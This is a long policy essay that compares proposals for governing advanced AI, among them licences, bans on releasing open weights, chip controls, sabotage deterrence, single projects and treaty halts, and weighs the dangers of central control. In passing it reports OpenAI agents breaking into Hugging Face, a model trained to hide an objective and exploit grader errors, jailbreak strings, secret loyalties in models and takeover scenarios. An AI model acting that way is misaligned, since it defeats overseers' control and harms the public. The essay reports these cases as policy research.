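Officials can shut down a model that runs on its developer's computers, but they can't shut down every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They think such a release could be far worse than a rival superpower stealing the same model, because terrorists are much more likely than a government to make a biological weapon. The ban would not apply to less capable open models.

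Anthropic's position is narrower still. Willison quotes the company as saying it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could stop at either point. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, they argue, governments would have to restrict all open models, and even paid access to capable models over the internet. They ask anyone who favours restrictions to say in advance how far these should go, such as whether every new model would need approval or whether AI researchers could move abroad. A ban tied to one tested ability, such as virology, is a reasonable limit, though developers and officials would argue about whether a given model had crossed it.

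### Chip controls

Restricting advanced AI chips would constrain developers who ignore licences. The United States has limited sales of these chips to China since 2022, and Narayanan and Kapoor call these controls a modest intervention because countries often restrict exports of sensitive goods. Hendrycks and colleagues would go much further and treat the chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips.

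Features built into the chips could also help to enforce controls. A chip can estimate its location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. This is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The manufacturer could make a chip stop working if it crossed a forbidden border or failed to receive a regular electronic permit. Hendrycks and colleagues think updates to the chips' built-in software could add much of this without a redesign, but they don't expect it to stop all smuggling.

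American policy in 2026 was much less strict. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until an interim rule addressed this in November. A week later, the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping China obtain restricted chips.

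### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to hold back mainly because they fear one another. If one state seemed about to build a superintelligence, its rivals would want to stop it, because the system might escape control or might give its owner command of the world. They could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack its computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. A state that expected this would not start the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

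Under this arrangement, a few governments would each have a veto over everyone's most ambitious projects, without a central authority. The states would need to agree on what provokes an attack, place data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre running an ordinary chatbot service. Burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and the project would be exposed to sabotage in the meantime.

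A dangerous training run would be harder to detect than a nuclear attack, which weakens the nuclear comparison. A rival would have to discover the run inside a company that trains models all year. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. It slowed the Iranian programme but did not end it. The delays from repeated attacks of that kind might be worthwhile, but each attack would risk a war.

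### One project

A government could also build the most advanced AI itself and allow no competitors. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a new Manhattan Project for AI, which could lead to this. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version in which Washington uses emergency powers over industry to send chips to a desert compound. They object that the compound would be easy to spot by satellite and that China would not wait passively for the result. Many of the best researchers are Chinese citizens, so the project would also have to trust them or do without them.

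Several states could instead run the project together, an arrangement sometimes called a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory. Like the Baruch Plan for nuclear energy, it would require the leading states to give up their advantage first. Hendrycks and colleagues say policymakers have shown less interest in it than in the national project.

### Slowing down or stopping by agreement

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

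They reasoned that a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to a prisoner's dilemma. In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety urged the companies to coordinate with each other, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Anthropic has since announced a delay of at least six months on its own. A leading company can evidently pause for a limited time, though nobody knows yet how much it will lose by doing so.

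According to the AI Safety Newsletter, over 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out how governments could carry out such a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years.

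A council led by the United States and China would therefore govern the agreement, which would limit both computing and research. The council would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations (single arithmetical steps). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025, took about four and five times the upper limit, respectively.

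Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to the known ones. Governments would also ban research that makes general AI more capable and interview researchers to check. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Against a state that refused, members could use sanctions and eventually disrupt its projects by other means.

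Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the AI abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of cheating. In the MIRI proposal, Scher and colleagues address the suspicion of cheating, but on military demand they offer only the hope that leaders will come to fear superintelligence more than they want it. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and building up to the full agreement in stages.

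### How extraordinary are these measures?

Narayanan and Kapoor did not score these proposals one by one. The table applies their marks.

| Measure | Who decides | Precautionary? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests and audits | The developer | Yes | Hardly, because developers can decline | An executive order, but a non-binding one |
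| Compulsory tests or licences | A regulator | Yes | Yes for misuse | No, if a legislature passes them |
| Ban on some open weights | Governments that agree on a threshold | Yes | Yes, including researchers who use open models | No, if legislatures approve it |
| Chip export controls | Officials in exporting countries | Yes | Yes, including ordinary buyers | Partly, because officials have wide discretion |
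| Sabotage | Rival governments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One national project | The government that runs it | Partly, since the main aim is to win | Yes, if it takes chips from others | Yes, if it depends on emergency powers |
| Treaty to halt development | A council led by two states | Yes | Yes | No, if states ratify it normally |

The marks help in judging how a government justifies and adopts a measure, but they don't indicate how much freedom the measure takes away. For example, a treaty that stopped AI development worldwide could have fewer marks than an emergency order that delayed one product by a week.

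They also fit misuse better than loss of control. A developer is a third party when a criminal misuses its model, but OpenAI was responsible when its own agents broke into Hugging Face, and that harm has already happened. A rule that made companies isolate their agents during tests would therefore have neither of the first two marks. A ban on all larger models would have both, because it would restrict companies that had done nothing wrong to prevent a much larger disaster that has not happened.

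### What is law in December 2026?

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines and, if necessary, have a model withdrawn from the market. Developers don't need a licence before release, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

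China comes closer to requiring a licence, though its officials are concerned above all with political content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The rules exempt research and internal use, so they wouldn't cover an accident like the one at OpenAI, and they haven't stopped Chinese companies from giving away the weights of strong models. Leading Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments, and in 2025 the government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

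In the United States, the binding federal controls apply to exports. Federal testing and the White House accord are voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws that require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents, though New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. The three bills on frontier models and the ban on superintelligence from Sanders and Casar are still proposals.

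Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Lau and colleagues' count, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so an override would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

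Tighter chip controls have better prospects, because leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that Congress may act before the new members take their seats.

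### Are chips like uranium?

Licences, treaties and even threats of sabotage depend on knowing who is training which models. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips make this possible because, like enriched uranium, they are physical objects that few organisations can produce. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Algorithms and data are much easier to hide than chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the amount of computing used to train a model and its test scores.

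Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because they can be designed to report their location or switch themselves off. They are harder to control in other respects. A company in one country can rent chips in another without moving any hardware across a border. Chips also have a vast number of legitimate users, and a model trained on them can be copied as easily as any other file. Controls on chips might prevent anyone from training the first dangerous model, but if one were trained, they would do little to stop people from running copies, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

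Losing track of even a small share of chips could undermine a treaty with a limit of 16 chips. Suppose China had received the 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved, and inspectors lost track of one in a thousand. If each of the 880 missing chips did 10^15 useful operations a second, together they could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about 13 days. This would not be a catastrophe in itself, because better models are already free to download. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI trained Grok 4, a frontier model released in 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations. The same 880 chips would need 18 years for a run of that size.

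The most important difference is that the amount of computing needed for a given level of AI falls much faster than the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Later bombs need much less uranium than the one dropped on Hiroshima, but every design still needs kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. A limit on computing, by contrast, becomes looser each year unless the regulator tightens it. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restrictions will therefore have to become increasingly severe, and that surveillance of data centres will become less practical.

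### How far behind are open-weight models?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation has little time to work, because they think publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average gap at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so they don't prove that the gap shrank by three quarters.

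Test scores may also understate how far open models trail the best ones. Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests without making it as useful as its rivals for other tasks. And the best model is not always on sale to the public. Anthropic first released Mythos to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and to about 200 in June, so an open model that equalled everything the public could buy might still have trailed Mythos in finding software flaws.

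If open models lag closed ones by three months, governments have three months after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. A law that took 18 months to come into effect would be far too late. Controls would have to be in place already or lengthen the lag.

### How quickly does training become cheaper?

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which found that the computing needed halved about every eight months. The study's plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the yearly fall was about fourfold. Chips also deliver more computing per dollar over time, so the total cost of a given capability could fall sixfold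 a year if progress is fast.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run. The time until someone else can get the same result for $1 million is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year. The last column shows how much delay a control would add if it made the run ten times as expensive for everyone outside the approved group.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Delay from a tenfold increase in cost |
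|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 7.8 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.3 years |

Very few organisations can spend $100 million on one training run, but thousands of companies and some wealthy individuals can spend $1 million. The calculation leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, which make the real barrier higher. It also assumes that newcomers learn the better methods, which companies increasingly keep secret.

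The same arithmetic explains why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in 4.2 years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group allowed outside a monitored facility, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations but about a week to perform 10^22. If a research ban slowed the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.7 times, the same reduction would take twice as long. They fear that without a ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, and they consider such monitoring wrong and perhaps impossible.

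Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and an inspector counting chips would have had no warning of it.

### Would a few months be worth having?

Defenders of control can reply that falling costs help the leaders too. A company with $100 million to spend gets a much better model each year, and one with $1 million stays behind it. The most advanced training remains in a few very large data centres, which are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. If the danger comes from whoever has the best AI, as it does in a race for superintelligence, controls on those data centres could work for a long time. They would work much less well if the danger comes from a fixed level of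 ability, such as expert skill in making viruses, because reaching that level keeps getting cheaper however far ahead the leaders are.

The present lag of a few months also arose under weak controls. Developers of open models could study published research, rent restricted chips abroad and train on the answers of leading models. Smugglers evaded American export controls, which the government also relaxed. We therefore can't infer from the present lag how long it would be if governments enforced strict rules. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that strict rules are what they object to, and that China would have its own reasons not to enforce them.

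Even a short delay has some value. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that tests before release, if governments do them well, could give defenders more time to prepare for a new capability, but they think a few months is too little to rely on as the main defence. That is true if defenders do nothing with the time, but three months is long enough to fix many software flaws once someone has found them, and two years may be enough to develop and mass-produce a vaccine. Only the more demanding controls could delay a capability by two years, and no government has tried them on AI.

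## What dangers would central control bring?

Controls strict enough to delay a dangerous capability by years would also determine who builds, examines and commands AI. Critics think this could make a catastrophe more likely. They raise technical objections about what happens when everyone depends on one model or one barrier, and political objections about what the people in charge might do.

The objections don't apply equally to every kind of control. Under a monopoly, one body builds the most advanced AI and stops everyone else from doing so. Under a prohibition, nobody builds it, as in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted. Licensing falls in between, because several developers can hold licences but a costly procedure may leave only a few in business.

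### When everyone uses the same model

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare reliance on a few AI models to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A computer worm spreads only among machines that share the flaw it exploits, so popular software allows larger outbreaks. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. It disabled thousands of Bank of America cash machines. An AI model could have a similar weakness, such as a string of text that bypasses its safeguards. The same string might then work in every product built on that model, including a bank's help desk and a hospital's records system.

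Suppose that any model has a 5 per cent chance each year of a serious flaw that attackers find first. If everyone uses one model, there is a 5 per cent chance that all users are exposed at once. If five models share the market equally and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one has such a flaw rises to 23 per cent, but the chance that all five do is about one in three million. On average, 5 per cent of users are exposed each year in either case.

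Variety therefore helps when damage grows faster than the number of systems affected. If a fifth of hospitals lose their records, the others can take their patients, but if every hospital loses its records, those patients have nowhere to go. Variety makes things worse when a single bad model could cause a disaster, for example by helping someone make a pandemic virus. Much of the dispute about centralisation depends on which of these situations people have in mind.

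Real models also share more flaws than the calculation assumes. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of apparent gibberish that defeated the models' safeguards, then tried the same strings on closed models. They worked most of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2 per cent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Having several developers gave some protection, though less than five independent models would.

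A single model is also easier to repair. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that the Slammer worm exploited six months before the worm spread, but many owners hadn't installed it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for all users at once. But a mistake in an update would also reach all of them at once, and it can do great damage without any attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

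### When the barrier fails

Early in 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta's approval process no longer controlled who could use the model. LLaMA was too weak for this to matter much, but Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a society that relies on such a barrier as its main defence. Besides leaks, they mention that safety training can stop working and that adversaries can learn to train their own models. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could be enough to defeat the barrier.

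But a restriction that eventually fails leaves people no worse off than if it had never existed, unless they neglected other defences in the meantime. A ban on releasing AI models with expert knowledge of viruses doesn't stop a government from stockpiling masks. The objection therefore holds only if there is reason to expect neglect, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer a political one. They argue that voters like restrictions because they fall on the companies that create the risk, and that a president can impose some of them alone, while protecting hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how politicians will behave rather than evidence of a flaw in the restrictions themselves.

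Under a prohibition, unlike an authorised monopoly, there would be no advanced AI weights to steal, so the main danger is that a secret project succeeds. The violator would then have a monopoly on a system that nobody else could match and that no outside researcher had studied. If a secret project succeeded under an authorised monopoly, the authorised project could at least use its own advanced AI to respond. Anyone who designs a prohibition therefore has to plan for its failure.

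### Fewer people looking for faults

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when only a few companies know how to build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety work needs. An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 gives some idea of how much this access matters. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Four teams is a tiny sample, but the result is what one would expect.

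Whether central control leads to secrecy depends on the form it takes. A public body could give inspectors more than the six days that Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. A military project would have strong reasons not to, and its staff couldn't easily publish what they found. Secrecy is less of a problem with a prohibition because there is no new system to inspect, but a broad ban on AI research could also stop people from learning how to make later systems safe.

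Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer that wants to judge every user's intentions centrally has a reason to collect more data about each user. For example, a chatbot could better tell whether a chemistry question is innocent if it could read the person's search history. The developer also has a reason to let the model make safety decisions by itself, because it trusts the model's training more than it trusts its customers. Both choices give AI systems more access and autonomy, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is what makes them dangerous. This is a good objection to leaving safety to model developers, but a weak one against a regulator that limits what those developers may build.

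### Who would a ruler still need?

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. People who want to seize a state have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working, and each soldier or official could refuse.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a general could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass every test but later obey someone other than their official commanders. Or a few officials or executives could keep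 the best systems to themselves and use their advantage in planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they were strong enough to act openly.

All three become easier when there is only one advanced system. A secret loyalty in one supplier's model matters much more if the army, the police and the tax office all use that model, and nobody has exclusive access to a capability if rivals have it too. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share their best systems with several institutions, and want governments to buy from several suppliers. They also propose audits for hidden loyalties. The Anthropic experiment suggests these can work when the auditors see the weights and training data.

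No existing AI could replace an army, so the full scenario is speculative, like an AI takeover. In both, armed forces come to depend on AI, so anyone who doubts that armies would ever hand over so much has a reason to discount both dangers. But a takeover requires institutions to hand over power carelessly, whereas a leader planning a coup would do it on purpose.

A ruler could also benefit from AI long before robots replace soldiers. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of some 16 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on even more informants. Much of the work consisted of listening, reading and filing, which AI can already do. A much smaller staff could now watch as many people, and fewer employees would be there who might refuse on grounds of conscience.

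In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the label as a worrying example of state control over AI. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Because there were several suppliers, Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the government of advanced AI, but it did make the government's demands public. In a state monopoly the objectors would have been employees with security clearances, and they could have gone to prison for talking to a newspaper.

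### Tyranny with nowhere outside it

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, considers what would happen if such a regime covered the world. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century were mostly short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to move towards a market economy after Mao. In a preview of the chapter for Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck.

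Caplan answers that a regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. To keep up with richer and freer countries, a regime has to let able young officials learn about those countries, and what the officials learn weakens their belief in the regime. A world government would have no such countries to keep up with, so it could raise its future leaders without their knowing of anything better. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains that Caplan also worries about technology that would prolong a dictator's life and so postpone the succession.

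North Korea is an awkward case for Caplan. It has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, with a rich democracy next door. It did this by keeping out foreign news and accepting poverty, so outside comparison is evidently a weaker threat than he suggests. But North Korea can't conquer its neighbours or stop everyone from leaving. *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, also stresses the importance of being able to leave. People who dislike their government can sometimes move abroad, but under a world government they would have nowhere to go.

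In his chapter, Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. If such a tyranny is as bad as the catastrophes that a world government would prevent, the government would have to reduce the chance of those catastrophes by about 25 percentage points to offset the added risk of tyranny. Caplan's figures are guesses, and in a later post for Econlib (2008) he said that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that any reader who feared for their own future was taking him too seriously.

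80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than 5 per cent, because few long-lasting regimes would be truly perpetual. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Caplan's forecast was for a regime lasting a thousand years, not for ever. The charity also expects some increase in global cooperation to be worthwhile because it would help with other catastrophic risks, but says it doesn't know how to weigh that benefit against the risk of totalitarianism. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. That would require several unlikely events, but if a world government already existed, would-be tyrants could skip the conquest.

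Whether any of this applies to AI policy depends on how much the central body controls. A treaty that bans very large training runs would leave nearly 200 states with their own armies, laws and borders. They could still compare themselves with one another, and people could still emigrate, though not to escape the ban. Caplan's argument is much stronger against a world authority that alone has advanced AI, because other states might then be independent only in name.

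A central body set up with narrow powers could gain broader ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear controls had to be built only once, while new digital technologies will keep arriving and each will prompt demands for similar powers. In one of their historical examples, terrorism with dynamite helped the FBI to expand its surveillance. In another, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill in 1995 whose first draft would have criminalised putting any bomb-making information on the internet, but Congress eventually passed a much narrower law, which applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

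### Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that warnings about superintelligence are a bid for power. The people who warn most loudly, he says, are often building it. By presenting themselves as reluctant guardians against a danger, they attract investment and justify making the decisions themselves. Each company can also say that it must hurry because its rivals are less careful. Meanwhile, he says, attention shifts away from harms that AI already causes, such as software that times the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers.

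Even if O'Sullivan is right about the motives, the danger could be real. A company that sells fire alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Altman's motive is a reason to give his opinion of the risk less weight than a test that outsiders can repeat, but it isn't a reason to discount the test. The companies also didn't invent the idea, which O'Sullivan himself traces to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, long before anyone could raise money on it. He replies, in effect, that wealthy donors in the effective altruism movement have since paid for much of the research and placed sympathisers in government. That is a fair reason to ask who funds a study, but the same argument would cast doubt on any cause with rich supporters.

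The evidence is better on whether the warnings distract people. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about AI destroying humanity made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The experiments measured public opinion, so they don't show whether the warnings distract lawmakers, who have limited time.

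O'Sullivan thinks the story favours "minimal regulation". Other critics suspect the opposite, that large companies want heavy rules because small rivals can't afford to comply. Both can't be the main explanation, and the companies' record doesn't fit either very well:

- **A licensing agency.** Altman asked the US Senate for one in May 2023. Two years later he told senators that having to get government approval before release would be disastrous. In 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory federal tests.
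- **California's SB 1047 (2024).** This bill would have required developers of very expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it.
- **California's SB 53 (2025).** Anthropic endorsed this milder transparency law. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.
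- **The European code of practice (2025).** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

SB 1047 is the most telling case, because it would have applied mainly to the largest developers and left small ones alone. Several of the largest developers did not support it, which counts against the claim that they were using fear to obtain rules that protect them. OpenAI has tended to favour regulation in general but resist specific proposals, at least until 2026. Anthropic has supported binding rules more consistently, which could reflect conviction or a belief that its customers value caution.

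Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, could happen whatever the companies intend today. Amodei compares frontier models with aircraft, and American aviation has suffered from capture in two forms. Until 1978 a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled domestic market, and approved none. A separate agency, responsible for safety, let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A licensing authority for AI could likewise shut out newcomers, be too lenient with incumbents, or both.

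O'Sullivan would still consider requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they deploy it, and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. The catastrophists propose both measures too. He differs from them mostly over who should decide, and would give workers, local communities and citizens' assemblies a say.

### Monopoly and prohibition compared

| Objection | One body builds advanced AI | Nobody builds it |
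|---|---|---|
| Shared flaws | Strong if everyone uses its model | Weak, because older models remain in use side by side |
| Leaks and breakouts | Thieves can take the model | A secret project would face no equal |
| Less outside research | Strong, especially if the project is military | Moderate, if the ban covers safety research |
| Coups | Strong | Weak while the ban holds |
| Lasting tyranny | Strong if the monopoly is worldwide | Depends on how intrusive the inspections become |
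| Regulatory capture | The project's contractors gain | Companies with older models face less competition |

Most of the political objections are much stronger against monopoly than against prohibition, yet some writers direct them at central control in general. Prohibition instead deprives everyone of the benefits of the forbidden systems, including new medicines and better defences. It can also gradually become a monopoly. A council with the power to stop all large training runs could grant itself an exception, and its members would already control the inspectors.

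### Would several projects be safer than one?

Access to AI would still be unequal without a monopoly. A handful of companies build the best models, and they sometimes withhold them from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Their internal checks can be weak. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control of the board, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. O'Sullivan tells this story to show that money is more powerful than rhetoric about saving humanity. It also gives defenders of public control a good reply, since a government at least faces elections and courts.

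Security, which at first looks like the strongest argument for a single project, does not clearly favour one. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to thieves in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 41 per cent. A single project with the same protection would have a 10 per cent chance, and that risk would have to quadruple before the project lost its advantage. It could also spend more on security. But it would attract every hostile intelligence service. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets from the original Manhattan Project to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American one. Governments can also impose stricter security on several companies without merging them.

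The effect on racing is harder to predict. Merging American developers would end the race between them, and the combined project might have enough of a lead over China to slow down at a critical moment. It might equally use all the developers' chips to go faster, and alarm China into speeding up too. Having no rival would not guarantee restraint either. The main reason for building an American atomic bomb was the fear that Germany would build one first, but by the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos as a result, but almost everyone else kept working on the bomb.

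The clearest advantage of having several projects is protection against abuse of power, because rivals can expose one another and employees who object can work elsewhere. Defenders of a single project answer that law can bind it, that courts could review its decisions, and that foreign inspectors could monitor it. Five institutions, say, could also each hold part of the key to the encrypted weights, and three would have to agree before anyone could use the model. This would protect the weights in storage, but once the model was running, whoever commanded the guards at the data centre could ignore the keyholders.

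American surveillance provides some evidence on how well courts restrain a secret programme. From 2006 a special court that met in secret allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked the court's order in 2013. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. The checks worked in the end, but they took nine years and an illegal leak. The agency also had no means of resisting the courts, whereas a body with sole control of superhuman AI might.

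In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 essay for the research group Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson found the effects of a single project on racing and security unclear. They leaned against it, mainly because it would concentrate power. Their conclusion seems right if the worst outcome is a tyranny. Someone who thinks any one careless developer could end civilisation should give more weight to the number of developers, and may reasonably prefer a single project.

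Governments could centralize only some stages of the work. They could confine the most dangerous training to a few inspected sites and still buy AI for the army, the courts and the tax office from different suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one supplier's model would then affect only part of the state.

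## How fast is AI being adopted?

If AI changes society slowly, legislatures, courts and employers have time to adapt, and governments have less reason to accept the dangers of central control. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast that this change will take decades on an account of how technologies spread.

They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require firms to reorganise and lawmakers to change the law.

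In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches each stage with a type of measurement. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, measure invention. "Uplift" studies, which compare people's work with and without a product, measure innovation. Surveys measure adoption, and economic statistics measure diffusion. A record benchmark score is therefore good evidence of invention but weak evidence of any change in the economy.

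### What slows AI on the way to its users

Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expect the benefits and risks to come mainly from use. They therefore give little weight to limits to invention, such as researchers' tendency to concentrate on popular ideas. For example, researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades.

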